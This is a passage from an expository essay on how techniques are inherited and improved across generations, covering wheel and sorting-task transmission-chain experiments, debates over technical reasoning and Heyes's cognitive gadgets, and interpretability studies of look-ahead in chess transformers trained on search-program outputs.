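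The evidence that speed rose is stronger than the evidence that understanding stayed the same. Derex and colleagues estimated that understanding scores changed by −0.04 points per generation, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.25. A gain of 0.25 per generation would add one point between the first person and the fifth, so the data don't rule out a modest improvement in understanding.

### Passing on a theory

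In another 14 chains, participants also left the next person a written theory of up to 340 characters, which had to complete the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". Speed rose at about the same rate as in the chains without theories. Understanding again changed little, although the last people in these chains scored slightly higher than the last people in the others.

Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant. Of the 56 people who inherited one, only six received a theory that covered both inertia and centre of mass. Another 15 received one about inertia alone, 17 received one about centre of mass alone, and the other 18 received irrelevant ideas.

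The partial theories changed what people tried. Participants who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, while those who inherited one about centre of mass pushed the top and right-hand weights far out. Compared with people who had no theory, both groups did better on questions about the property they had read about and worse on questions about the other.

The theory may have drawn participants' attention away from centre of mass, or they may never have seen a wheel from which they could learn about it. To separate these explanations, Derex and colleagues looked at participants who had inherited no theory but had built only balanced wheels. They too understood inertia better than centre of mass. The theories therefore probably limited understanding by narrowing the range of wheels that people watched roll, although this analysis was exploratory.

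In this task, at least, people who inherited an explanation explored less than people who inherited only examples. Derex said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that participants "get stuck with a partially correct solution". The narrower exploration didn't slow the chains' improvement, because there were only two properties and better knowledge of one offset worse knowledge of the other. A bow has many more properties, and knowing one better would hardly make up for neglecting the rest.

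### Did understanding really stay flat?

Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon were working on a rival theory when the Lille results appeared. They attribute much of technological progress to technical reasoning, a largely non-verbal ability that lets people reason about the physical properties of objects and apply what they learn in one situation to another. As one of them recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they noticed that "no difference" was never the right answer on the Lille test. Participants who expected the three answers to be equally common might have chosen it about a third of the time and lost those points even if they knew the right answers.

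If so, even someone who understood the wheel perfectly would have scored only 6.7. Such a bias would lower every generation's scores alike, so it couldn't eliminate a rise. But it would shrink a rise by a third, and a small rise is easy to miss in a ten-question test with 14 people per generation.

The Lyon group built a copy of the apparatus with a steel axle instead of a wooden one. They wrote two new tests of 24 questions, each with four possible answers and no "no difference" option, and added a control group who never worked with the wheel. This time understanding rose across the generations along with speed. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* later reported the same result in another chain experiment, where participants received only partial or degraded information. The participants' solutions also grew more alike over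 the generations, as one would expect if people were working out good designs for themselves instead of copying blindly.

Neither result establishes that better understanding made the wheels faster. The faster wheels could instead have improved understanding, since people late in a chain inherit them and so have better examples to learn from.

A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). They used the ten pairs from Lille but removed the "no difference" answer. Scores rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. The faulty answer is therefore probably not the only reason Derex and colleagues saw no improvement.

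Högberg and colleagues also graded the written theories from 0 to 4. The grades rose over the first four generations, and people who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels. They think the prediction test measures the wrong skill, because participants practise building wheels but are tested on comparing them. That may be right, but the theories are an imperfect measure too. Each participant had read the previous person's theory, so later participants could copy a good one. The last people in the chains wrote worse theories, probably because they knew nobody would read them.

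So people probably learn something about the wheel by working with it that a ten-question test can miss. Even so, the chains in the Lille experiment came close to the maximum speed while most participants had an incomplete or mistaken account of why.

### The wider dispute over technical reasoning

Derex and Boyd had replied to the general theory before the Lyon replication appeared. They argued that Osiurak and his co-author Reynaud overestimate how much a person can learn by inspecting an object. Participants in experiments can examine simple objects undisturbed for as long as they like, whereas a learner outside the laboratory may need considerable social skill to get a proper look at someone else's harpoon.

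Derex and Boyd also thought the theory confused what people learn on a particular occasion with what they already knew. Osiurak and Reynaud had pointed out that physics graduates would retain more of a lecture by Einstein than people who know no physics. Derex and Boyd replied that this may have more to do with the graduates' earlier education, much of which they got from other people.

Their most practical objection is that nobody has time to work out alone how to make everything they need. Even if somebody could work out how to build a kayak from driftwood and sealskin, a kayak is useful in the Arctic only to a person who also has warm clothes, a harpoon and many other things. This is a good reason to expect people to inherit most of their techniques, but it doesn't show how much they reason when they modify one.

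Osiurak and Reynaud, replying to commentators in *The elephant in the China shop* (2020), denied that their theory plays down social learning or makes people omniscient about technical matters. The two sides now agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. In the encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture* (2026), Derex treats it as an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it.

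Some of the disagreement comes from how the terms are used. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, a reply to a later review by Osiurak and two colleagues, Heyes observes that they first equate causal understanding with technical reasoning and then treat technical reasoning as one kind of causal reasoning. They distinguish it from associative learning, which links observable events, by saying that it deals with unobservable things such as forces. But Heyes finds it unclear whether they mean ordinary reasoning applied to physical objects or a special way of thinking. If it is ordinary reasoning, the experiments show only that people in present-day Western societies tend to use their general intelligence when they handle tools.

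The wheel tests can't settle whether participants understood the forces involved. A participant who has watched compact wheels win can predict that the more compact wheel in a pair will win, even if she has no notion of inertia.

Heyes also criticizes researchers in the tradition of Boyd and Richerson. They define copying as one person behaving in some way and another then behaving in a matching way, and they deliberately leave open what happens in between. This definition has worked well for mathematical models of populations, but it makes copying a poor guide to whether people search internally, since a person could arrive at a matching wheel by thoughtless imitation or by comparing it in her head with several others.

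### Where the search took place

In the Lille experiment, participants could tell which of two wheels was better by testing both on the track and comparing their speeds. Each chain tested 25 of the 20,736 possible wheels, about 0.1%. Each person after the first began with results from trials that somebody else had run, and for that person those trials were outer search.

Even random trials would have produced good wheels. If someone tries n wheels at random, on average a fraction 1/(n + 1) of all possible wheels will be better than the best one found. That is about 17% after five trials, and about 4% after 25 trials in a chain that never loses its best wheel. One person with 25 random trials could do equally well, but Derex and colleagues didn't run that comparison. In a task this small, the generations may contribute little more than extra trials.

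But in both versions of the experiment, participants were much more likely to put the wheel's centre of mass in the middle or towards the upper right, where it helps, than elsewhere. Derex and colleagues say that this intuition almost certainly speeded up the improvement. They could not tell whether it came from an innate sense of physics, from handling similar objects or from school, though participants with a background in physics or engineering scored no better on the test. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American that learners "do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques".

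In Lille, Lyon and Gothenburg, speed usually dipped a little when a new person took over, which Högberg and colleagues interpret as newcomers trying something of their own instead of copying what they had inherited. Participants also had some control over what the next person received. The experimenters passed on each participant's last two wheels, whether or not they were the best, so a participant who found a fast wheel early had to return to it or improve on it before the trials ran out.

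A methods review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, concludes from such experiments that cumulative culture requires only selective copying of successful solutions. Copying explains how good wheels persist, but not where new ones come from. In these chains, they came from people with fairly good hunches. It is not known whether those hunches involved internal search. One student may have imagined three arrangements and chosen the most promising, while another may have used a heuristic, feeling that the top right should be heavy and moving a slider. Either way, the proposals did not have to be very accurate, because a bad one would show up in the next run and do little harm.

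That is a favourable condition. A hunter who tries a bad bow may go hungry, and he will need many shots to tell whether a bow is slightly better or he was just lucky. The wheel's parts were also fixed, so no participant could add a fifth weight or change the axle. In Derex's terms, participants were exploiting a given set of physical effects more efficiently, not adding a new one. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, even homing pigeons improve in this way, as their flights become progressively more efficient.

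### How much individual problem-solving a culture needs

Researchers can switch reasoning off for a few generations in a simulation, but not in an experiment with people. In *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* (2020), Miu and Morgan modelled populations in which each agent has a technique of ten steps, with ten numbered options for each step. They had in mind procedures such as processing cassava, a root that contains cyanide and takes several days of fermenting, drying and cooking to make safe.

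Each option has a base payoff, but the agent receives all of it only if the option fits the two steps before it:

received payoff = base payoff × exp(−d₁² / 2σ²) × exp(−d₂² / 2σ²)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the number of the option chosen for this step and the numbers of those chosen for the previous step and the one before that.
- σ sets how forgiving the task is. A small σ makes the task hard.

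With σ at 5, the easy setting, a mismatch of one with the previous step reduces the payoff by 2%. With σ at 1, it reduces the payoff by 39%. With σ at 0.1, the hard setting, it eliminates nearly all of the payoff, so an agent can't improve a technique by picking the best option for each step separately.

The agents differed in foresight. A near-sighted agent compares the ten options available at each step and ignores their effect on later steps. A long-sighted agent also considers the next two steps, so it compares up to 1,000 combinations. If it makes these comparisons in its head, it is clearly doing internal search, although Miu and Morgan allow that the agents might learn the payoffs by trial and error instead.

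The agents also differed in how they used what they inherited. Under refinement, an agent copies one member of the previous generation and then uses its own foresight to improve on the result. Under recombination, it copies each step separately from one of several predecessors, favouring those whose techniques perform best overall. In a 60-generation run of recombination, only the first generation uses foresight, because it has nobody to copy. A third group of populations recombined first and refined afterwards.

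Among agents that both recombined and refined what they had copied, long-sighted agents did 55% better than near-sighted ones on hard tasks and 10% better on easy tasks. The best results on hard tasks came from long-sighted agents that only recombined, which did 12% better than equally long-sighted agents that also refined. On easy tasks, the agents that also refined did 2% better.

Miu and Morgan attribute this to variety. When agents refine their techniques, each improves its own as far as it can see, until the whole population has settled on much the same technique, often a mediocre one. Recombination preserves more variety. It also weeds out options that work only in unusual combinations, because a technique containing them tends to fail when its steps are mixed with those of other agents' techniques. After many generations, the surviving options work well together, though no agent has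 worked out why.

The simulation suggests that a population can do very well when only a few of its members search, provided that those few search well. The effect was modest. Populations typically ended only about 10% above what an intelligent individual achieved alone, partly because the long-sighted agents were already so good. Refinement also helped repair copying errors when these were frequent. Miu and Morgan compared populations in which everyone followed the same rule, but they expect a mixture of refiners and recombiners to do better than either type alone.

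The model also holds the payoffs fixed for all 60 generations. Recombination can only rearrange options that agents already have, so apart from lucky copying errors, every option in the final generation goes back to an agent in the first generation that chose it by comparing alternatives. If the cassava changed, or the population moved to a place with a different root, the descendants might have no suitable option to copy, and somebody would have to compare alternatives again.

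## Sorting procedures passed down twelve generations

A technique made of fixed steps may fail when the materials change, but people also inherit procedures in which each step depends on what has happened so far. A baker who has learned to add water when the dough feels dry can cope with flour she has never used before. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) examined how such procedures survive by asking 3,450 people recruited online to put six images into a hidden order.

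### Twenty populations with the same problem

Participants saw the images in a row and could do nothing but choose two at a time to compare. The two images swapped places only if they were out of order. Participants earned more for reaching the correct order with fewer comparisons.

The first generation consisted of ten groups of 15 people who each worked alone. Two populations descended from each group, and each ran for another 11 generations. In one, participants saw the scores of eight people sampled from the previous generation and chose up to three to learn from. In the other, they learned from a random mix of predecessors whose scores they could not see. Everyone left a demonstration and a written description of their method for the next generation.

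| How participants learned | Mean score, all generations | Mean score, generations 9 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.33 | – |
| From a random mix of predecessors | 0.399 | 0.433 |
| From predecessors they chose by success | 0.493 | 0.514 |

The theoretical maximum was 1. People who worked alone found the correct order in only about 6.5 of their ten scored trials.

Thompson and colleagues also gave people who worked alone much more practice, a comparison the Lille wheel experiment lacked. These people completed 52 trials, as many as four successive participants had in total. They still did worse than participants who chose their teachers by success, but better than those who learned from a random mix of teachers.

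### Two ways to sort six images

Among participants whose method the researchers could identify, 80% used either selection sort or gnome sort, two procedures that computer scientists already knew. The two differ in how they would sort, for example, six images that start in the order 2 4 1 3 6 5, where each number is an image's correct place.

In selection sort, a participant compares the first position with each of the others in turn, which brings image 1 to the front. She then repeats this from the second position, and so on along the row.

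| Positions compared | Pair that swaps | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2, 1-3, 1-4, 1-5, 1-6 | 1-3 | 1 4 2 3 6 5 |
| 2-3, 2-4, 2-5, 2-6 | 2-3 | 1 2 4 3 6 5 |
| 3-4, 3-5, 3-6 | 3-4 | 1 2 3 4 6 5 |
| 4-5, 4-6 | none | 1 2 3 4 6 5 |
| 5-6 | 5-6 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 |

She makes the same 15 comparisons whatever order the images start in. They always produce the correct order, for a score of 0.55.

With gnome sort, she compares only neighbours. After a swap, she follows the image that moved left and compares it with the next one on its left. When a pair doesn't swap, or the image reaches the left end, she starts again one place to the right of where she last started.

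| Comparison | Positions | Result | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-2 | no swap | 2 4 1 3 6 5 |
| 2 | 2-3 | swap | 2 1 4 3 6 5 |
| 3 | 1-2 | swap | 1 2 4 3 6 5 |
| 4 | 3-4 | swap | 1 2 3 4 6 5 |
| 5 | 2-3 | no swap | 1 2 3 4 6 5 |
| 6 | 4-5 | no swap | 1 2 3 4 6 5 |
| 7 | 5-6 | swap | 1 2 3 4 5 6 |
| 8 | 4-5 | no swap | 1 2 3 4 5 6 |

She finishes after eight comparisons instead of 15 because she stops each sweep early. The images to the left are already in order, so once a pair doesn't need swapping, she has nothing more to check there. Gnome sort takes five comparisons if the images start in the correct order and 15 if they start in reverse. The average over all 720 possible starting orders is about 11.

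### Why gnome sort often failed to spread

Of the 150 people who worked alone, 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort. Most of the others used no method that the researchers could identify.

Gnome sort is hard to carry out because the participant has to remember where a sweep began while she follows an image to the left. Simpler methods come more easily, even to children. Yang, Thompson and Kidd (2025), in *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, asked 123 children aged four to nine to sort six cartoon rabbits, hidden behind a wall, by height. Without being taught, 67 of them at some point produced the characteristic pattern of selection sort or of shaker sort, which sweeps back and forth along neighbouring pairs. Yang and colleagues did not observe gnome sort and suggest that its demands on memory may be why, though their analysis would have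 had trouble detecting it.

Gnome sort is also hard to copy. A learner can memorize the 15 comparisons of selection sort as a list, but memorizing the eight comparisons in the table above wouldn't help her. Repeating them on a reversed row would leave it unsorted, because the row has 15 pairs out of order and each swap of neighbours corrects only one. She has to work out the rule behind the comparisons. People seem to be good at this from an early age. In *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, Pitt, Leib and colleagues (2026) showed children a few sample patterns and found that they probably inferred the underlying rules, including children who had never been to school.

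Still, many participants who saw a good method did not master it. In the populations with visible scores, 85% of the participants who scored above 0.6 had learned from someone who also scored above 0.6. But 65% of those who learned from such a person did not reach 0.6 themselves. If only about a third of learners master a method, each user needs about three learners to keep the number of users steady.

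Participants who could see scores sought out the best performers, so gnome sort got enough learners to become the dominant method in eight of the ten populations with visible scores. By the last two generations, more than half of the participants who could see scores used it. Where participants could not see scores, selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations because it was easier to pass on.

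Many people invent selection sort for themselves, so its success is only modest evidence of inheritance. The spread of gnome sort is better evidence, because both kinds of population began with the same people and the same discoveries.

Thompson, van Opheusden and Griffiths (2022) ran a follow-up, *Does transmission modality influence algorithm transmission rates?*, to find out whether participants learned more from demonstrations or from written descriptions. They planned three groups of 150 people, who would get demonstrations, descriptions or both. Participants passed on complex methods mainly through demonstrations, although descriptions helped too. People can evidently show others a procedure that they would struggle to put into words, which is one more reason not to judge what the Hadza bow makers could do by what they could say.

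### A flexible procedure that needs no search

Someone using gnome sort compares images but does not have to compare plans, because the rule and the last result always determine her next step. In Demski's terms, this is control, and it counts as a heuristic even though she has to remember where the sweep began. Selection sort requires even less of her, because the computer makes the swaps and she only works through a list.

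Yet either method works on a starting order that nobody in the population has seen. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model assumes that every situation requires a completely distinct policy. The 720 starting orders require different swaps, but one short procedure produces all of those swaps.

A participant who searched would consider several pairs before each comparison, estimate how much she would learn from each, and pick the most informative. Each comparison has only two possible results and there are 720 orders to tell apart, so no method can average fewer than about 9.5 comparisons. Gnome sort averages 11, so searching would save her at most one or two. In a task with less regular structure, the gap between a good routine and good planning could be much larger.

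Search may still have helped people acquire these procedures. The 20 people who used gnome sort alone may have imagined several methods before settling on it, or may have drifted into it over repeated trials. The comparisons the researchers recorded do not show which happened. A learner may also compare several possible rules in her head while she works out what a demonstrator is doing. She would then search when learning the procedure but not when using it.

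### Inheriting ways of thinking

In the populations that preserved gnome sort, participants chose whom to learn from, and people may partly inherit how they make that choice. Heyes (2019) notes in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* that adults and older children sometimes follow explicit rules, such as copying the boat builder with the biggest fleet. She argues that people learn such rules from one another. The rules vary between cultures. Fijians, for example, are less likely than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education.

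Heyes argues that cultural evolution shapes "not just what we think but how we think it". Her clearest example is reading. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved genes for reading, yet literate people have specialized mental machinery for it, which they acquired by being taught. More controversially, Heyes makes the same argument about imitation, language and the ability to attribute thoughts to others.

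Internal search could also be inherited. Suppose a chess teacher tells her pupils always to find three possible moves and imagine the opponent's reply to each before choosing. Like gnome sort, this rule is an inherited technique that a pupil may follow without knowing why it works, but anyone who follows it is searching internally. Here the inherited technique is itself a search, so the fact that a skill came from other people is no evidence that its user doesn't search.

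There is better evidence that people inherit methods of checking their thoughts than that they inherit planning, which is not one of the four abilities Heyes's book examines in detail. In *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020), Heyes, Bang and colleagues argue that people learn from others how to monitor and judge their own thinking. Schoolchildren learned more in mathematics and from texts when teachers taught them to set goals and question themselves. In test preparation, children learn to reread a question that seems too easy, in case the obvious answer is a trap. What people learn this way can carry over to other tasks. When people received feedback on how confident they were in judgements about what they saw, their confidence also became more accurate in a memory task.

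Search involves coming up with alternatives and evaluating them. A person who rereads a question and reconsiders her answer is doing the second, and the school studies are less informative about the first. They also show that teaching improves checking, but not that checking originates in culture. Heyes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seriously investigated their stronger claim, that cultural selection has refined these skills over generations.

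Planning also depends on executive functions, such as holding information in mind and suppressing impulses. Heyes had argued that genetic evolution helped expand these functions in humans, alongside learning and culture. In a commentary on her book, Senne Braem and Bernhard Hommel argued that executive functions are cultural products, partly because training and context change them so much. Heyes replied that she now found this plausible, though she wondered how wild animals would get enough of the right social interaction to develop theirs.

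Some of the tools people inherit for thinking are outside the head. Edward Baggs and two colleagues objected to Heyes's sharp distinction between the mind's mechanisms and the things people make. Someone who writes down the intermediate steps of a long division, for example, is using the paper as part of her thinking. People can also search on paper, by listing several plans and crossing out the worse ones. Those who do this have inherited writing and, quite possibly, the habit of making such lists.

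The psychologist Marco Del Giudice considers Heyes's case against innate abilities premature. He accuses her of selecting evidence and of applying a double standard, in which any finding that contradicts a rigid theory of innateness counts in favour of learning. He also pointed out that she had misreported a twin study. Heyes had written that identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins in their ability to imitate, but the study found that they were more alike and attributed about 30% of the variation to genes. Heyes conceded the mistake and replied that her case rested on experiments in which training changed how people imitate.

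Del Giudice doubts that twin studies can settle the matter. He points out that chess is a cultural invention, yet genes account for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's interest in it and aptitude for it. More broadly, he objects that Heyes makes readers choose between instincts that need almost no learning and gadgets that owe almost nothing to genes. Many abilities may instead develop to a basic level with little help and depend on learning for the rest. If the ability to compare plans is one of these, the chess teacher's rule improves something her pupils could already do.

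## Chess networks trained on the output of a search program

Researchers have trained neural networks on the answers of chess programs that search, then had the networks play without an external tree search. This is the closest machine parallel to inherited technique, because the search program compares the alternatives and the network learns only from the results. Researchers can also choose exactly what a network learns from and examine its internal states afterwards. It is harder to say how much of a human pupil's play she owes to her teacher, because she brings abilities of her own to her lessons.

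Hubinger and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that a network able to play chess well without a hand-written tree search would plausibly have to learn something like one internally. Researchers can also use networks trained on a search program's output to test this conjecture, by measuring how well the networks play and finding out what they compute while choosing a move.

### Learning from Stockfish's verdicts

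Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess, allowing 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. Their largest network had 270 million parameters.

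This is amortization, because nearly all the searching happens before training. The trained network then produces each estimate in one pass through its 16 layers, however difficult the position is. The network had less to learn from than the people in the sorting experiment, who could watch their predecessors make each comparison. Its training data contained one number for each move, but not the lines of play used to calculate it.

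In one test, the network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required the whole winning sequence. It did not simply memorize the answers, since chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions also appeared in the training data.

A small program chooses each move by running the network once for every legal move and playing the one with the highest estimate. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as play without explicit search. Strictly speaking, comparing about 30 candidates is an outer search one move deep. But the program never examines the opponent's replies, so any allowance for them has to come from the network.

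Elo ratings measure chess strength and predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 400 points higher should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. The network reached 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 in a tournament among programs. Stockfish reached 2711 in that tournament with the same 50 milliseconds per move that it had when it produced the labels. With a gap of 412 points, the network should score about 9% against Stockfish, the program it learned from.

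Ruoss and colleagues called a rating of 2895 grandmaster level, but Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer the term "master level" in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. Online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls.

Some of the network's weaknesses came from information missing from the labels. Every forced checkmate had the label 100%, so the network could not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. In a winning position, it sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added a rule to the surrounding program that let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when both the network and Stockfish scored all five above 99%. So the player on Lichess did sometimes use a search program, but only when the game was practically won.

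### Stronger networks that need only one pass

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, provides a different source of training data. Like AlphaGo's policy network, Leela's learns to match a tree search's preferences among moves. It predicts how often the search visited each move, since the search visits promising moves more often. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network of 243 million parameters on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself with search. They also changed how the network represents relations between squares, because opposite corners of the board can be as relevant to each other as neighbouring squares.

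In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) improved on this with a smaller network of 191 million parameters. The ratings below are on the same scale because both groups fixed the network of Ruoss and colleagues at its original rating of 2299.

| Network | Passes through the network per move | Rating | Operations per move (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | one for each legal move | 2299 | 427 |
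| Monroe and Chalmers | one | 2347 | 12.8 |
| Monroe and colleagues | one | 2374 | 7.6 |
| Monroe and colleagues | one for each legal move | 2466 | 152 |

The networks in the middle two rows are the most relevant because the program around them doesn't try out moves. Each network gives every move a probability in a single pass, and the program plays the most probable one. These networks play at least as well as the network of Ruoss and colleagues, with a small fraction of the computation.

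Monroe and colleagues also found that it made virtually no difference which kind of network had guided the search that produced the training games. They infer that the searching player's strength is what matters.

A grandmaster may choose a sharp line because she can calculate her way through it, but a pupil who copies her will soon be in positions he can't handle. Miłosz and colleagues describe the same problem in chess networks trained on a search program's moves. The move the search selects is not always the best one for a player that cannot search, and a network playing alone reaches different positions from those in its training games.

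The 2026 network was therefore trained further by playing against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its playing strength was the same or slightly higher. A copy trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points, so puzzle results are an unreliable guide to how well a network plays whole games.

Adding search still makes a network much stronger. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network's rating rose from 1658 without search to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. The gains shrank as the number of searches grew, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. The leading engines all use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, but these come from a different rating list and are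 not comparable with those in the table.

### Future moves inside Leela's network

To find out whether good play in a single pass comes from heuristics or from something more like calculation, researchers have to examine the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes and sends to the next. Leela's network is convenient for this because it computes a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

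One method is probing, in which researchers train a small separate model to predict a fact from the network's activations, such as where a piece will move on a later turn. If the small model succeeds, the activations contain the fact, but the network may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the network on one position, then on a slightly altered position where the original best move is no longer best. They rerun the first position, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the probability of the original best move drops sharply, the network's output depended on information stored at that square in that layer.

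Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied both methods to a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network was trained on data from an earlier model's tree searches. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not, because look-ahead is most likely where simple rules fail.

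In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece moves there until the third move.

Overwriting the third move's destination square in layer 10 typically lowered the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Overwriting even the most influential of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, typically had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only 37%.

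Jenner and colleagues also found one way this information reaches the first move. The transformer has components called attention heads, which here carry information between squares, and one head often carried it from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

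Other heads follow the ways particular pieces move. When the researchers stopped these heads from carrying information about what the piece could do after the third move, the effect was at least as large in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

A probe identified the third move's destination 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a network with random parameters, so the probe was not computing the move on its own.

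These results apply to difficult positions that the network solves and do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. Most importantly, Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several, so they had strong evidence of look-ahead but not of search.

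### Evidence of a second line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer lines of play and to alternative ones. The fifth move had a clear effect in some kinds of puzzle and very little in others. A probe found only a weak signal for the seventh move, which is the player's fourth turn. Some of the same attention heads seem to handle the third, fifth and seventh moves, so the network has probably learned something more general than a separate method for each distance.

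To study whether the network considers alternative lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles that each had two good three-move lines, and where the network gave each line's first move a probability of about one half. Overwriting the destination of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Cruz found evidence that the network represents up to seven moves and that it considers two lines, but not that it compares two seven-move lines.

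A network's move probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers one move's score makes the others more likely, even in a network made up entirely of heuristics. Cruz's stronger evidence is that disturbing a later move in a line changes how the network scores the first one. The network appears to score two candidate moves partly by where they lead, and it chooses the one with the higher score. That would be internal search, though on a very small scale. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

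If Leela's networks search internally, their search doesn't work much like Stockfish's. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network by replacing its components with approximations that are easier to interpret. They traced which internal features affected each candidate move and found that the pathways for different moves run largely in parallel. A tree search can use what it learns about one line to decide which line to examine next, but a network with a fixed number of layers has much less opportunity to do so.

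In one example from Lin and colleagues, White can checkmate immediately with the queen. The network gives that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They traced the mistake to a defensive consideration that the network weighed too heavily. A program that checked the result of every legal move, even just one move deep, would always rank the checkmate first.

Whether Leela's network searches also depends on how one defines search. *Evidence against learned search in a chess playing neural network*, a post replying to Jenner and colleagues, argues that the network does not search. In the discussion of that post, one participant doubted that there is a sharp boundary between pattern recognition and reasoning, and preferred to argue about the particular structures inside the network. That seems sensible, since the experiments give clearer evidence about those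 structures than about what to call them.

### A correct line and the wrong move

The network sometimes finds the right move by looking ahead but plays a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first, but the final layer did not.

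The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. Probes found the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Patching gave the same pattern as before, with somewhat smaller effects. But 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved. Caution therefore helps in some positions, but it was probably a major cause of these failures.

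When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the puzzles the network had failed, an average of 93% of the search's visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have favoured the right answer. The network had probably never been trained on such positions, and it applied a preference that works well in more ordinary ones.

This network also has an output that estimates which side will win. In 97% of the failed puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose, so comparing the two positions would have avoided the mistake. This probably helps explain why the 2026 network of Monroe and colleagues solves 97.2% of puzzles when a program evaluates the result of every legal move, but 93.5% when it chooses in one pass.

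Finding a search-like mechanism in a network like Leela's is not enough to predict what the network will do. Hubinger and colleagues described a system whose behaviour follows from ranking candidates by an internal objective, but Leela's network combines look-ahead with learned preferences, and the preferences sometimes decide the move.

### Positions the teacher never labelled

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how well copied skill carries over to kinds of positions absent from training. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on the data of Ruoss and colleagues to predict Stockfish's preferred move in one pass. Before training, they removed every position that could arise only after a pawn had become another piece, such as one with three white queens.

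| Positions | Legal moves | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than a player starts with | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial positions with up to 15 knights and four rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Nobody had programmed the rules into the network or prevented it from choosing illegal moves, so its knowledge of how pieces move transferred well. Its judgement of which moves are good transferred less well. The last column makes this decline look larger than it is, because a starting position offers many reasonable moves and a player with 15 knights may have many ways to win. The network fully solved 54.7% of puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, where usually only one move is good, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles.

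The researchers got clearer evidence by entering the network in tournaments against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess, the network's rating was 115 points above the level 2 version's, which implies a score of about 66% against it. In Chess960, the network's rating was 124 points below the same version's, which implies a score of about 33%. Much of the network's skill evidently depended on familiar positions, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

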